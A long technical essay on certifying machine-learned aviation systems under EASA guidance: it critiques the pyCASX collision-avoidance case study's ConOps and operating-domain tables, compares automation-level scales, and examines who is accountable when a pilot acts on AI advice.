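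The method was tested on HCAS and VCAS, simplified horizontal and vertical systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. The full systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations, so this result doesn't show that a Safety Net for them would fit. The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. That is enough if the system rounds each measurement to the grid before using the network, but a network that receives unrounded values could still make errors between grid points.

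### What does objective CO-04 ask for?

Under CO-04, the developer defines and documents the ConOps. EASA expects it to cover seven subjects:

- the end users listed under CO-01
- their goals and high-level tasks, from CO-02
- operational scenarios, told from the end user's point of view
- the task allocation scheme
- the way end users interact with the system
- the OD, including operating limits
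- risks that the developer has already identified, with any mitigations

EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions taken in response to a triggering event, in a given context, to fulfil a task. The set of scenarios has to include degraded modes as well as normal operation.

EASA doesn't prescribe an order of work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* takes one from ISO/IEC/IEEE's requirements standard:

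1. Describe the current system, its technology and the standards that apply to it.
2. Justify the change and explain what the AI component will alter.
3. Describe the proposed system.
4. Define who does which task.
5. Describe operational scenarios, including some outside the system's design conditions.

The developer then defines the OD separately. None of the five steps covers known risks, so a developer who follows the method has to add them.

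### The five steps applied to pyCASX

#### The current system

The pyCASX preprint names ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu as the current systems and lists the standards that define them. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to shrink those systems' tables, but an airline pilot reading the ConOps would want to compare pyCASX with TCAS II, the system in the cockpit. The comparison would reveal changes that the preprint doesn't discuss. For example, TCAS II never tells a pilot to turn, and two aircraft that both carry it coordinate their advisories so that one climbs while the other descends.

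#### The reason for the change

The stated reason is to reduce the memory ACAS Xu needs, which benefits the manufacturer. If the compression is exact, the pilot should notice no difference.

Boniol and colleagues saved memory without machine learning by compressing the tables with binary decision diagrams, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the situation that share any branches leading to the same answers. One diagram reproduced the advisories for about 90 million situations without error, using fewer than 500,000 nodes. The diagrams leave out the scores behind each advisory, which could be a drawback in a system that weighs several intruders against each other.

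A system compressed this way contains no machine learning, so its developer would not have to meet any of the objectives on training and data. A complete ConOps for pyCASX should therefore explain why using neural networks justifies the extra evidence those objectives require.

#### The proposed system

The preprint describes pyCASX as a last resort against mid-air collisions. It works in European class C airspace, where air traffic controllers handle all instrument and visual flights. Both aircraft must carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, speed and altitude using satellite navigation. The system uses these data to calculate whether another aircraft is on a collision course and, if so, issues a vertical or horizontal advisory.

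When several intruders are on a collision course, pyCASX announces the strongest advisory if the advisories don't conflict. The preprint assigns conflict resolution to one of the system's functions but gives no rule for it. If the advisory for one intruder is to climb and for another to descend, the pilot might hear one of the two, a compromise such as "maintain altitude", or nothing. The preprint also gives no rule for a single intruder when VCAS recommends a climb and HCAS a left turn.

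The system assumes no coordination between aircraft. If both carry pyCASX, each could tell its pilot to climb.

The ADS-B requirement is also difficult to meet because European rules require the equipment only on heavier or faster aircraft that fly by instruments. A light aircraft whose pilot navigates by sight may have none, in which case pyCASX would not detect it. The ConOps should warn pilots that other aircraft may be nearby even when the display shows none.

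#### Who does what

The system detects the intruder, selects an advisory and announces it. The pilot decides whether the manoeuvre is safe and, if so, flies it.

Who "the pilot" is remains open. The preprint rates its own identification of end users as only partly complete, and its table of operating conditions includes both pilots on board and remote pilots. A fuller list, with invented training requirements, might look like this:

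| End user | Responsibilities | Goal | High-level task | Assumed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | Judges whether the manoeuvre is safe; flies it by hand | Avoid a mid-air collision | Respond to a resolution advisory | Type rating; vertical and horizontal advisories in the simulator every six months |
| Pilot monitoring | Watches speed, climb rate and traffic; informs the controller | Avoid a mid-air collision | Monitor the response and report it | Same as the pilot flying |
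| Remote pilot | Judges the advisory from the ground; sends the command | Avoid a mid-air collision | Respond to a resolution advisory over a data link | Remote pilot's licence; practice with a delayed or broken link |

The remote pilot probably needs a separate ConOps because he or she can't look out of the window or feel the aircraft approaching a stall, and every command takes time to reach the aircraft.

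#### Scenarios

The preprint marks the requirement for operational scenarios as completely fulfilled, but neither version of the case study includes a scenario. The general description of an encounter could serve as an outline for one, but it has no triggering event, times or degraded mode, so it doesn't meet EASA's definition.

### From the ConOps to the OD and the ODD

The engineers turned the description into an OD table by dividing the surroundings into layers and asking what in each layer could affect the system. They then derived a separate ODD for each of the two machine-learned parts, VCAS and HCAS.

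For VCAS, they first kept only the OD conditions that affect vertical advisories. They converted some of these into the form the network receives and added the properties of the sensors. They then drew a diagram of an encounter, with everything that describes the two aircraft, and identified the pilot's reaction time from it. Finally, they searched the existing VCAS data for anything they had missed and found nothing.

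| In the OD | What happens to it | In the VCAS ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of each aircraft, 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Becomes a difference | Relative altitude, −10,000 to 10,000 feet |
| Vertical rate, −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Stays | The same range |
| Horizontal airspeed, 0 to 600 knots | Drops out | None (but HCAS keeps it) |
| Ability to climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute or more | Stays | The same limit |
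| Satellite positioning by GPS | Becomes a property of the sensor | GPS inaccuracy: none |
| No entry | The encounter diagram adds it | Pilot reaction time: 0 seconds |

The finished ODD for VCAS has 16 attributes. Three describe the airspace, eleven describe the two aircraft and their pilot, and two describe GPS accuracy.

Some of the numbers are consistent with each other. The ODD covers the last 60 seconds before the aircraft lose separation. If one climbs at 5,000 feet per minute and the other descends at the same rate, their relative altitude changes by 10,000 feet in that minute, which matches the limit in the table. If two aircraft fly head-on at 600 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 20 nautical miles in a minute, which is the minimum ADS-B range in the OD.

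#### Where the tables and the ConOps disagree

The ConOps restricts the system to Europe, but the OD includes every latitude and longitude on Earth. The OD also excludes terrain on the grounds that class C airspace contains none, but Mont Blanc rises to more than 15,000 feet and the OD's lower altitude limit is 10,000. The preprint leaves terrain to the ground proximity warning system, so the ConOps should state which system the pilot follows if the collision-advisory system advises "descend" while the ground proximity system warns "pull up".

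The crew also need to know what protects them below the lower limit of 10,000 feet. An airliner passes through that height on every flight, often in busy airspace around an airport. If TCAS II provides the protection there, the aircraft has to carry both systems, and the ConOps must describe the change from one to the other.

Adverse weather is another excluded condition. Under the preprint's definition, operators must not use the system in an excluded condition, or must switch it off. A crew that met a thunderstorm would therefore have to turn off their collision avoidance system while steering around the cloud, perhaps towards other traffic. The table doesn't define "adverse" or specify who operates the switch. The developer may have meant only that weather doesn't affect the calculation, in which case the developer should remove the exclusion.

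The performance limits also need checking against real aircraft. For horizontal advisories, the aircraft must be able to turn at 3 degrees per second. At a typical cruising speed of 450 knots, this takes a bank of about 51 degrees, while airline pilots normally stay within about 30. A heavy airliner near its maximum altitude may also be unable to climb at 2,000 feet per minute. These limits would suit a small, agile drone, but they rule out using the system for much of an ordinary airline flight.

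Part of the problem is the table format. EASA wants the OD to account for dependencies between parameters, such as a climb rate that falls with altitude. The published version of *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* acknowledges that its tables can't express these, because each row gives one range that applies everywhere.

#### What the ODD leaves out

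The ODD for HCAS omits the previous advisory, although the logic uses it in every decision. It has only five values, so a developer could easily add it. Without it, the data team doesn't know how many examples to collect for each value, and a network could learn first advisories well but changes of advisory badly.

The ODD gives HCAS an airspeed range of 0 to 600 knots, which is wider than the available data can support. Christensen and colleagues report that the open-source version of HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. If pyCASX uses this version unchanged, an airliner at cruising speed is inside the ODD but much faster than anything in the network's training data.

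Most of the distributions column is also empty, because the engineers plan to fill it in after collecting the data. This is risky because a developer who works in that order describes the collected data, even if they differ from what the aircraft will meet in service.

### What does a response time of zero seconds cost?

The ODD sets the pilot's reaction time, from the announcement of the advisory to the start of the manoeuvre, at 0 seconds. The preprint takes this value from earlier research but acknowledges that a system must account for the delay to issue its advisories early enough.

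The designers of TCAS II allowed pilots about five seconds to start responding to a first advisory, and about two and a half seconds if the advisory then changes.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, when the pilot hears "climb". If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft descends another 125 feet. It also starts its climb five seconds late, which adds another 125 feet to the loss once it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft is then 250 feet below where an immediate response would have put it. At the OD's maximum descent rate of 5,000 feet per minute, it would descend 417 feet before the pilot began to respond.

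Safety researchers commonly define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A loss of 250 feet could therefore turn a safe encounter into a near mid-air collision.

The reaction time of zero also contradicts the ConOps, which requires the pilot to judge whether the manoeuvre is safe before flying it, because that judgement takes time. Since the ODD includes only a reaction time of exactly 0 seconds, every human pilot would use the system outside its ODD.

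To solve the problem, the developer would have to recalculate the original table, retrain the networks and rebuild the Safety Net, not just change the number in the table, because the delay affects which advisory is best and when to issue it. Assuming a five-second delay for every pilot would be better than assuming zero but still crude, because some pilots take longer than others. The preprint cites a 2011 method that includes uncertain pilot responses in the calculation.

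### What are its teaming mode and AI level?

Neither version of the case study gives pyCASX a teaming mode or an AI level. The engineers replace the clause on teaming with an ellipsis when they quote CO-01, and CL-01 is not among the seven objectives they consider. The classification below is therefore an inference from EASA's definitions, and neither EASA nor the engineers have confirmed it.

The teaming mode should be "none", because pyCASX only recommends a manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out.

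To find the AI level, a developer would start from the pilot flying's high-level task, responding to a resolution advisory. Receiving the ADS-B data and displaying the result involve no machine learning, so the developer would leave them out of the classification. The machine-learned part supports a decision by selecting one manoeuvre from several, so the system is Level 1B.

The pilot decides whether the suggested manoeuvre is safe, and the aircraft doesn't carry it out until the pilot acts. This choice is narrow, because the system offers one option and allows only seconds to consider it, and a reviewer might object that the system really makes the decision. But EASA accepts a single suggestion at Level 1B.

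pyCASX is harder to approve than its Level 1B classification suggests. A wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder, so the safety assessment would probably put the networks at assurance level A or B, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning. A Safety Net would be strong evidence that the advisories are correct, but the developer couldn't use it to claim a lower assurance level for the networks.

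### A normal scenario

In this invented example, an airliner is flying level at 24,000 feet in class C airspace and clear weather. Another airliner should have stopped its climb at 23,000 feet but keeps climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. Both have working ADS-B and GPS. The trigger comes when the second aircraft is 600 feet below the first and 24 seconds from their closest point of approach. The pilot takes five seconds to respond.

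| Seconds to closest point | pyCASX | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Announces "climb" and displays a rate of 1,500 feet per minute | Checks speed and climb performance | Checks the traffic display |
| 19 | Keeps the advisory on the display | Disconnects the autopilot and raises the nose | Calls out the actual climb rate |
| 16 | Recalculates and finds no reason to change the advisory | Holds 1,500 feet per minute | Tells the controller about the advisory |
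| 0 | Continues until the aircraft are moving apart | Continues to climb | Watches speed and traffic |
| After passing | Announces "clear of conflict" | Returns to 24,000 feet | Tells the controller that the conflict is over |

If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then pulls up at a quarter of a g, the aircraft pass about 435 feet apart vertically, compared with about 560 feet if the pilot responds instantly. A test team can run this scenario in a simulator with real pilots and record when they start to climb to see whether five seconds is realistic.

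### A degraded scenario

pyCASX relies on GPS for its own position, and the ADS-B reports from other aircraft depend on it too. The engineers assume that GPS has no errors, because at high altitude only uncommon causes such as solar storms would produce large ones. But deliberate jamming has become a regular problem for airliners in parts of Europe, so a developer should include it.

In this example the aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet with no other traffic nearby:

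1. The GPS receiver reports that it can no longer determine a position.
2. The system removes all traffic from its display, sounds a tone that pilots can't confuse with an advisory and shows "collision advisories unavailable".
3. The pilot monitoring reads the message aloud and tells the controller.
4. The pilot flying stays on the cleared route and altitude. Both pilots look out for traffic, and neither plans a manoeuvre from memory of the last display.
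5. GPS returns. The system compares its position with the aircraft's inertial navigation, which works without satellites, for 30 seconds before it restores the display.
6. The pilot monitoring checks that the message has gone and informs the controller.

Step 5 requires a connection that pyCASX doesn't have, since its only sensors are GPS and ADS-B. That connection is therefore a new requirement that came from writing the scenario.

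The developer should also consider what happens if GPS fails five seconds after the system issues a "climb" advisory. If the advisory disappears, the pilot may level off and fly back into the other aircraft's path. If it stays, the pilot may follow an outdated instruction. Keeping the last advisory until the predicted closest point has passed seems safer, but the team would have to test it, and the crew would have to know about it beforehand.

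False signals are harder to handle than missing ones. A transmitter on the ground can make a GPS receiver calculate a plausible but wrong position. Every value then lies inside the ODD, and the system may issue a confident advisory against an aircraft that is somewhere else. TCAS II is less exposed to this because it measures distance by exchanging signals directly with the other aircraft's transponder. A developer could add the same method to pyCASX as an independent check.

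### What if the autopilot flies the advisory?

Suppose the manufacturer makes one change to the system, so that the autopilot now starts the recommended manoeuvre immediately. The pilot watches and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. Airbus already offers an autopilot mode that follows TCAS II advisories, but that function has no AI level under Issue 2 because TCAS II contains no machine learning.

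For pyCASX, the change raises the AI level from 1B to 2A and the teaming mode from "none" to "cooperation". The autopilot now carries out the model's choice without waiting for the pilot, so the higher level applies even though the autopilot is conventional software. The system doesn't reach Level 2B because the division of tasks is still fixed in advance and the system doesn't negotiate with the pilot.

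Level 2A also requires the pilot to be able to cross-check every decision. During a climb of about 20 seconds, the pilot can check the airspeed, the terrain and the position of the other aircraft, and can disconnect the autopilot if something looks wrong. It is much harder to tell whether a descent would have been better. A reviewer who considered this check too weak could argue for Level 3A. The developer would need simulator evidence that pilots notice a bad manoeuvre in time to stop it.

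Several parts of the ConOps would have to change as well. The pilot would no longer judge the manoeuvre before it began, so the system would need another way to avoid climbing into a stall or descending into a mountain. The pilot flying would monitor the manoeuvre and take over if necessary. A new scenario would have to cover a pilot who disconnects the autopilot by reflex halfway through the climb.

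However, the 0-second response time becomes almost realistic with an autopilot, which can react in a fraction of a second. In the normal scenario, the aircraft would pass about 560 feet apart.

But pilots sometimes fly by hand, and the autopilot can fail. An advisory timed for an autopilot would then come too late for a pilot who needs five seconds to respond. The developer could always time advisories for the slower response and accept more unnecessary alerts. The developer could instead calculate separate tables for the autopilot and the pilot, but two tables need more memory, and researchers turned to neural networks because memory was short.

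## How does EASA's scale compare with other automation scales?

"Level 2" can mean at least four things to people working on a diversion adviser. On EASA's scale, it is a system that can act while the pilot oversees it. On the scale for cars, it is a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In the plan for European air traffic management, it is a system that works out a solution for a controller to evaluate. On the oldest of these scales, from 1978, it is a computer that lists options.

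One version of the diversion adviser can be placed on all of these scales. It recommends one airport and gives its reasons. If the captain presses "accept", the software loads the new route and the autopilot follows it. The captain can choose another airport instead, or take back control at any time.

### Sheridan and Verplank: who decides?

The ten-level scale comes from research on underwater robots that people control from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer:

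1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
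7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

The scale ranks automation by who selects an action, whether the person has to approve it and, from level 7 upwards, what the person finds out afterwards. It doesn't cover who takes over if the computer fails.

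On the ten-level scale, the adviser is at level 5 because it needs the captain's approval to divert. If the manufacturer changed it to start the diversion after 30 seconds unless the captain cancels, it would be at level 6, and a captain too busy to answer would get a diversion instead of staying on the old route. EASA could place both versions at Level 2A, as long as the captain has time to cross-check the choice. The ten-level scale is more precise here, and a ConOps should also state exactly what happens when the pilot does nothing.

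### SESAR: how much of each function, and which role?

SESAR is the European programme for modernising air traffic management. It has produced two scales that are easy to confuse.

A SESAR project published the older scale, the levels of automation taxonomy, in 2012 after analysing 26 examples of automated functions on the ground and in aircraft. HARVIS used this A0-to-D8 scale. It separately rates acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a system gets four ratings and no overall level.

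For decisions, the adviser is at C2, where the system proposes options but the person can choose something else. For actions, it is at D3, where the system carries out a sequence that the person has started and can change or interrupt. If the captain could only interrupt the sequence, the rating would be D4.

The newer scale appears in the 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap* describes the air traffic controller's role at four of its levels:

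- Level 1, enhanced decision-maker: the controller makes every decision, using an overview of the feasible options.
- Level 2, director: the controller evaluates the system's best solution, improves it if necessary and has the final say.
- Level 3, supervisor: the controller chooses which tasks or aircraft the system handles and can override it.
- Level 4, safeguarder: the system runs by itself under the controller's supervision and suggests returning to a lower level when it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for.

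The adviser fits Level 2, although SESAR wrote the roles for controllers, not pilots.

Three of these role names resemble EASA's terms "directed", "supervised" and "safeguarded". This is probably deliberate, since the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *2.3 Why this update and what are the key changes?* states that the plan aligns SESAR's automation strategy with EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0. But a "directed" system in EASA's sense can act, while SESAR's director receives a solution from a system that only performs the supporting calculations. SESAR's description therefore fits EASA's Level 1B better than Level 2A.

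SESAR also uses its levels as targets. It expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 by 2030, at level 2 by 2035 and, in certain phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045. The level could still drop when a situation became too complex, whereas an EASA level stays the same throughout a flight.

### The FAA: what can the pilot still do?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies tasks instead of systems. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) has four categories:

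- *Assistive* automation helps the pilot perform a task.
- *Supervised* automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- *Alternative* automation performs the task without supervision, but may not work in all conditions. The pilot performs the task in the others.
- *Autonomous* automation performs the task without supervision, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

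These categories depend on whether the automation can do the task, whether the pilot has to monitor it and whether the pilot can still do the task. They therefore show when there is no human backup. Autonomous automation has to handle every operating condition because no pilot can step in.

The adviser falls into two categories. Helping to choose the airport is an assistive function because the captain still makes the decision. Loading and following the route is a supervised function because the automation does the work while the crew monitor it.

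The FAA says that it may be necessary to break a high-level task such as navigating into smaller ones, whereas EASA warns developers against dividing tasks too finely, because one small task can raise the level of the whole system. The FAA keeps each task's result separate, so dividing a task only makes the list longer. However, separate results don't show how hard it is to manage all the automated tasks together, and the FAA warns that their combined complexity can become a significant risk.

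The FAA's categories also apply to automation without machine learning. For example, the Airbus autopilot mode that follows TCAS II advisories would be supervised. If a pilot is on board but can neither override nor replace the system, a case that falls between EASA's Levels 3A and 3B, the FAA categories class the task as autonomous.

### SAE: who drives, and who takes over?

SAE J3016, the car industry's standard, has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene briefly. At Level 1 the system controls either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At all three levels the driver has to watch the road.

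At Level 3, the system does all the driving, including watching the road, under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system doesn't rely on the driver. If it fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions, it brings the car to a safe state by itself. A Level 5 system also doesn't rely on the driver, and it can operate wherever a human could drive.

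The SAE levels therefore depend on who controls the car, who watches the road and who takes over. Of these scales, only SAE's uses the response to a failure to separate two neighbouring levels.

The SAE levels don't cover the adviser's main function, because SAE excludes choosing a destination and planning a route from the driving task. A navigation app can therefore send a driver to the wrong place and still be at Level 0. An autopilot that follows the accepted route looks a little like Level 2, but that level would describe the autopilot, not the adviser.

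### One adviser on every scale

| Scale | What it measures | Where the adviser belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978) | Who selects and approves an action; what the person learns afterwards | Level 5 |
| SESAR taxonomy (2012) | How far the machine performs each of four functions | C2 for deciding, D3 for acting |
| SESAR Master Plan (2025) | The controller's role in decisions | Level 2, if applied to a pilot |
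| FAA categories (2025) | Who can perform each task, and whether the pilot must monitor it | Assistive for choosing, supervised for loading and following the route |
| SAE levels | Who drives, who watches the road and who takes over | Outside the scale |
| EASA AI levels (Issue 2) | What the system does for the user, and how much authority the user keeps | 2A to be safe; 1B is arguable |

The scales differ partly because their designers had different tasks in mind. Driving requires continuous responses to the road, so SAE's scale focuses on control and takeover. Sheridan and Verplank's scale focuses on a single decision, so it describes the "accept" button well.

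The scales also treat a mixed system differently. The adviser gives the captain considerable freedom in choosing an airport but automates much of what follows. The SESAR taxonomy and the FAA's categories preserve this contrast, while EASA's scale requires a single level. The dispute between 1B and 2A therefore takes up much effort under EASA's scheme but hardly arises under the FAA's, where a reviewer can record both that the pilot decides and that the machine acts.

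Converting results between scales is therefore unreliable. A supplier who knows only that a system is at level 5 on the 1978 scale can't work out its EASA level without asking what happens after the pilot approves.

### The case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. During a mission, a person may control some functions closely and delegate others, and the division may change from one phase to the next. The Board proposed that designers instead consider which functions to delegate in each phase, to whom, and with what trade-offs.

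In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and colleagues objected to ranking systems on a single scale of autonomy. They pointed out that "autonomy" combines two properties: how much a machine can do without help, and how free it is from outside control. An adviser might be able to plan and fly an entire diversion but need the captain's permission, while a cabin thermostat can do very little but needs no permission, so neither is clearly "more autonomous". They also argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, for example by having a pilot check routes instead of entering them.

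Sheridan later objected to how others used levels of automation. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the levels for automated cars, quote him as writing in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He cited the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that didn't suit their context.

Researchers also dispute whether levels predict how people perform. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. If this holds in cockpits, EASA's boundary between 1A and 1B is in a sensible place.

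In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such data could guide decisions about complex workplaces and questioned why design guidance still relied on a model "of questionable predictive value". In a later study with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the trade-off that the model predicts. Airline pilots have more in common with those operators than with people doing a simplified laboratory task, so the result is a good reason not to use an AI level to predict how crews will behave.

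### Why would a regulator keep them?

A regulator uses levels for a narrower purpose than a researcher does. EASA must be able to tell developers early which of its objectives apply to them. Without levels, each developer would have to negotiate its own list, and two companies with similar products could face very different amounts of work. A rough scale can prevent this even if it describes little of how crews and machines work together.

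In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue that certification in air traffic management should be proportionate to the risks of what a system does in operation, whatever technique its developers used. They also argue that levels of automation can help to scale the certification requirements.

When researchers applied EASA's levels and a SESAR scale to four concepts for managing airspace, they found it unclear how to classify functions that support decisions, detect something or make predictions. A diversion adviser has all three kinds of function if it detects a closed runway, predicts the remaining fuel and recommends an airport.

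A level of automation can be used together with a fuller description. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) combines levels with "team design patterns", reusable descriptions of how people and machines share work, to give designers a common language. EASA's ConOps could complement the AI level in a similar way, provided that people read both.

### Which criticisms apply to EASA's levels?

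The objection to a single ladder partly applies to EASA's levels, which form one. A diversion list and a resolution advisory are both at Level 1B, even though pilots have far less time to consider the advisory, so the levels don't rank systems by how difficult they are to use. They don't need to rank systems by danger, because EASA has a separate assurance level for that. The ladder would be much harder to defend if it determined all the evidence required.

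An AI level also doesn't show how the crew and the system share the work, because it stays the same even when the division of tasks changes during the flight. The Defense Science Board's criticism about changing phases therefore applies to the level, but not to a good ConOps, which includes the task allocation scheme and scenarios for different phases. The problem arises when an airline's training department or a sales brochure gives only the level.

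EASA's scale is less open to the criticism that it describes the machine instead of the joint task, because its classification starts with the user's high-level tasks. The same neural network can be at 1A or 1B depending on what the pilot uses it for. But the system's highest capability sets its level, which shifts the focus back towards the machine. If an airline removed the first officer, a Level 1B adviser would stay at 1B, even though the remaining pilot's job would be much harder.

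EASA's defence is weakest on repeatability. Levels reduce negotiation only if different people classify the same system the same way, and EASA's conflicting statements about automatic action make this doubtful for any advisory system with an "accept" button. EASA could test this fairly easily by having several reviewers independently classify a system from the same ConOps and comparing the results. If they often disagreed over whether it was 1B or 2A, a clearer boundary would help developers more than another level would.

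### How close are the FAA and EASA?

EASA and the FAA both say they want to harmonise their rules. In its summary of the 2025 joint safety conference, EASA (2025) named simpler, harmonised rules as one way to keep certification from taking longer as aircraft become more complex. In June 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that the two agencies had pledged to harmonise certification pathways and speed up the safe introduction of automated flight deck technologies. The pledge doesn't mention AI or set a date for common rules. At a panel with leaders of both agencies that month, NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, asked about AI, but the question was about its use in the regulators' own work.

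In *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, Warwick attributes the difficulty to the very different ways the EU and the US make rules, and gives AI as an example.

The FAA's and EASA's technical approaches are more alike than their rulemaking. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, concentrates on "learned" AI, which doesn't change in service, and leaves "learning" AI to research. EASA's Issue 2 also covers only frozen models. Both agencies start with less critical systems and settle the details project by project. The FAA seems slightly more cautious, because it suggests starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, while EASA accepts major effects.

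The FAA expected that harmonised methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It planned papers on specific uses of AI for early 2026 but set no date for advisory circulars, which would describe accepted ways to comply.

The agencies differ most over how to describe the relation between pilot and machine. The FAA insists that AI is a tool and cannot be a copilot, and it wants pilots to understand that they can't reason or negotiate with AI. In its 2025 framework, the FAA also tells designers to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant". EASA includes negotiation among the abilities of Proxima, its imaginary copilot.

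According to The Air Current, a trade publication, the emphasis on AI as a tool is part of an emerging industry consensus. EASA's vocabulary does not reflect that emphasis.

The FAA considers word choice a safety issue because describing software as a person makes it unclear who is responsible. In its view, when automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer, never to the AI itself.

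The 2025 framework divides the responsibilities further. The manufacturer must design a system that performs its intended function and is safe when pilots behave in ways the manufacturer can expect. The pilot must conduct the flight safely with the systems available, and the airline must support the pilot. If a fault in the adviser's model leads it to recommend a closed airport, the manufacturer is responsible for the fault, but the captain must still make a safe choice. If the manufacturer expects crews under pressure to accept the first recommendation, it must design for that and can't rely on telling them in the manual to check it.

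A developer seeking approval from both EASA and the FAA can use the same basic description of the adviser. For EASA, the developer would group the work into high-level tasks and assign an AI level to the whole system. For the FAA, the developer would split those tasks where the pilot's role changes and assign a category to each part. The description "The captain chooses the airport; the software loads the route after the captain accepts" would work for both agencies. "The AI teammate handles the diversion" would cause problems with the FAA and tell the EASA reviewer very little.

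## Who answers for a decision that the AI advised?

Suppose a captain accepts the diversion adviser's first choice, Lyon, and finds the runway there closed. People who then ask who was "responsible" may mean any of four things:

- *Task responsibility* is the duty to do a particular piece of work. The pilot monitoring may have had the task of checking for closed runways.
- *Authority* is the power to decide without someone else's approval. The captain had it.
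- *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision afterwards, for example to the airline or a regulator. The captain accounts for choosing Lyon, the airline for the crew's training, and the manufacturer for a list that included a closed runway.
- *Legal liability* is the obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. If passengers on an international flight suffer injuries, they normally claim against the airline, whoever made the mistake.

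At EASA's higher AI levels, software can have some authority. But it can't give evidence at a hearing or pay damages, so people still have to answer for what it does.

### The pilot in command has the final say

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft in Annex 2, its rules of the air. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) uses the same wording, giving the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command the final authority on the aircraft's operation and directly responsible for it.

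The UK kept the EU's rules of the air after Brexit. Under the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft according to those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain remains responsible while the first officer flies. The captain may depart from the rules only when safety makes it absolutely necessary. The US regulation similarly allows departures in an emergency that requires immediate action.

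These provisions make no exception for advice from software. Legally, a captain can treat the adviser's list like a weather briefing or a suggestion from the dispatcher. The captain has the final say, but the manufacturer and the airline are also accountable because they have their own duties.

### Does an adviser change who is accountable?

EASA holds that accountability is unaffected at Levels 1 and 2. This is easiest to accept up to Level 2A, where the user keeps full authority. At Level 2B the user gives up some authority but would still have to answer for the result, and EASA lists "managing shared operational authority" among the challenges its guidance has to address. The position is harder to apply than it looks, even for a purely advisory system.

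#### The pilot follows wrong advice

Suppose the adviser predicts 50 minutes of fuel on landing at Lyon, but the true figure is 15. If a conventional fuel display beside it shows 15 and the captain ignores the display, the captain bears much of the responsibility, as would a pilot who trusted a faulty gauge over a working one.

If the adviser's figure was wrong but was the only one available, the captain can still explain the choice by saying that the equipment was approved and the crew used it as the airline had taught them. The manufacturer then has to explain the wrong figure. EASA's position holds in that no accountability passes to the machine, but the less a pilot can check, the more the people who designed, approved and bought the system have to explain.

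#### The pilot rejects right advice

Suppose the captain chooses Geneva over Lyon because of a thunderstorm, and the aircraft runs off the wet runway. The recorder shows that the AI had ranked Lyon first. No rule required the captain to follow that ranking, but anyone reviewing the accident will know that the AI was right.

The captain is as accountable as before, but one who follows the AI's recommendation can point to it afterwards, while one who rejects it has to defend a personal judgement. A cautious captain may therefore conclude that agreeing with the software is safer for his or her career, even when there are good reasons to disagree. Airlines could weaken this incentive by judging a decision to reject a recommendation on what the crew knew at the time.

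#### The pilot has no time to judge

With a resolution advisory, the pilot has about five seconds to start responding and can't independently work out whether climbing is better than descending. The pilot can answer for responding promptly and flying the manoeuvre correctly. The people who designed and approved the advisory logic must bear most of the responsibility for the choice between climbing and descending.

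### When advice is almost an order

The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which reproduces the EU rule, requires pilots to immediately follow a resolution advisory from an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), such as TCAS II, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

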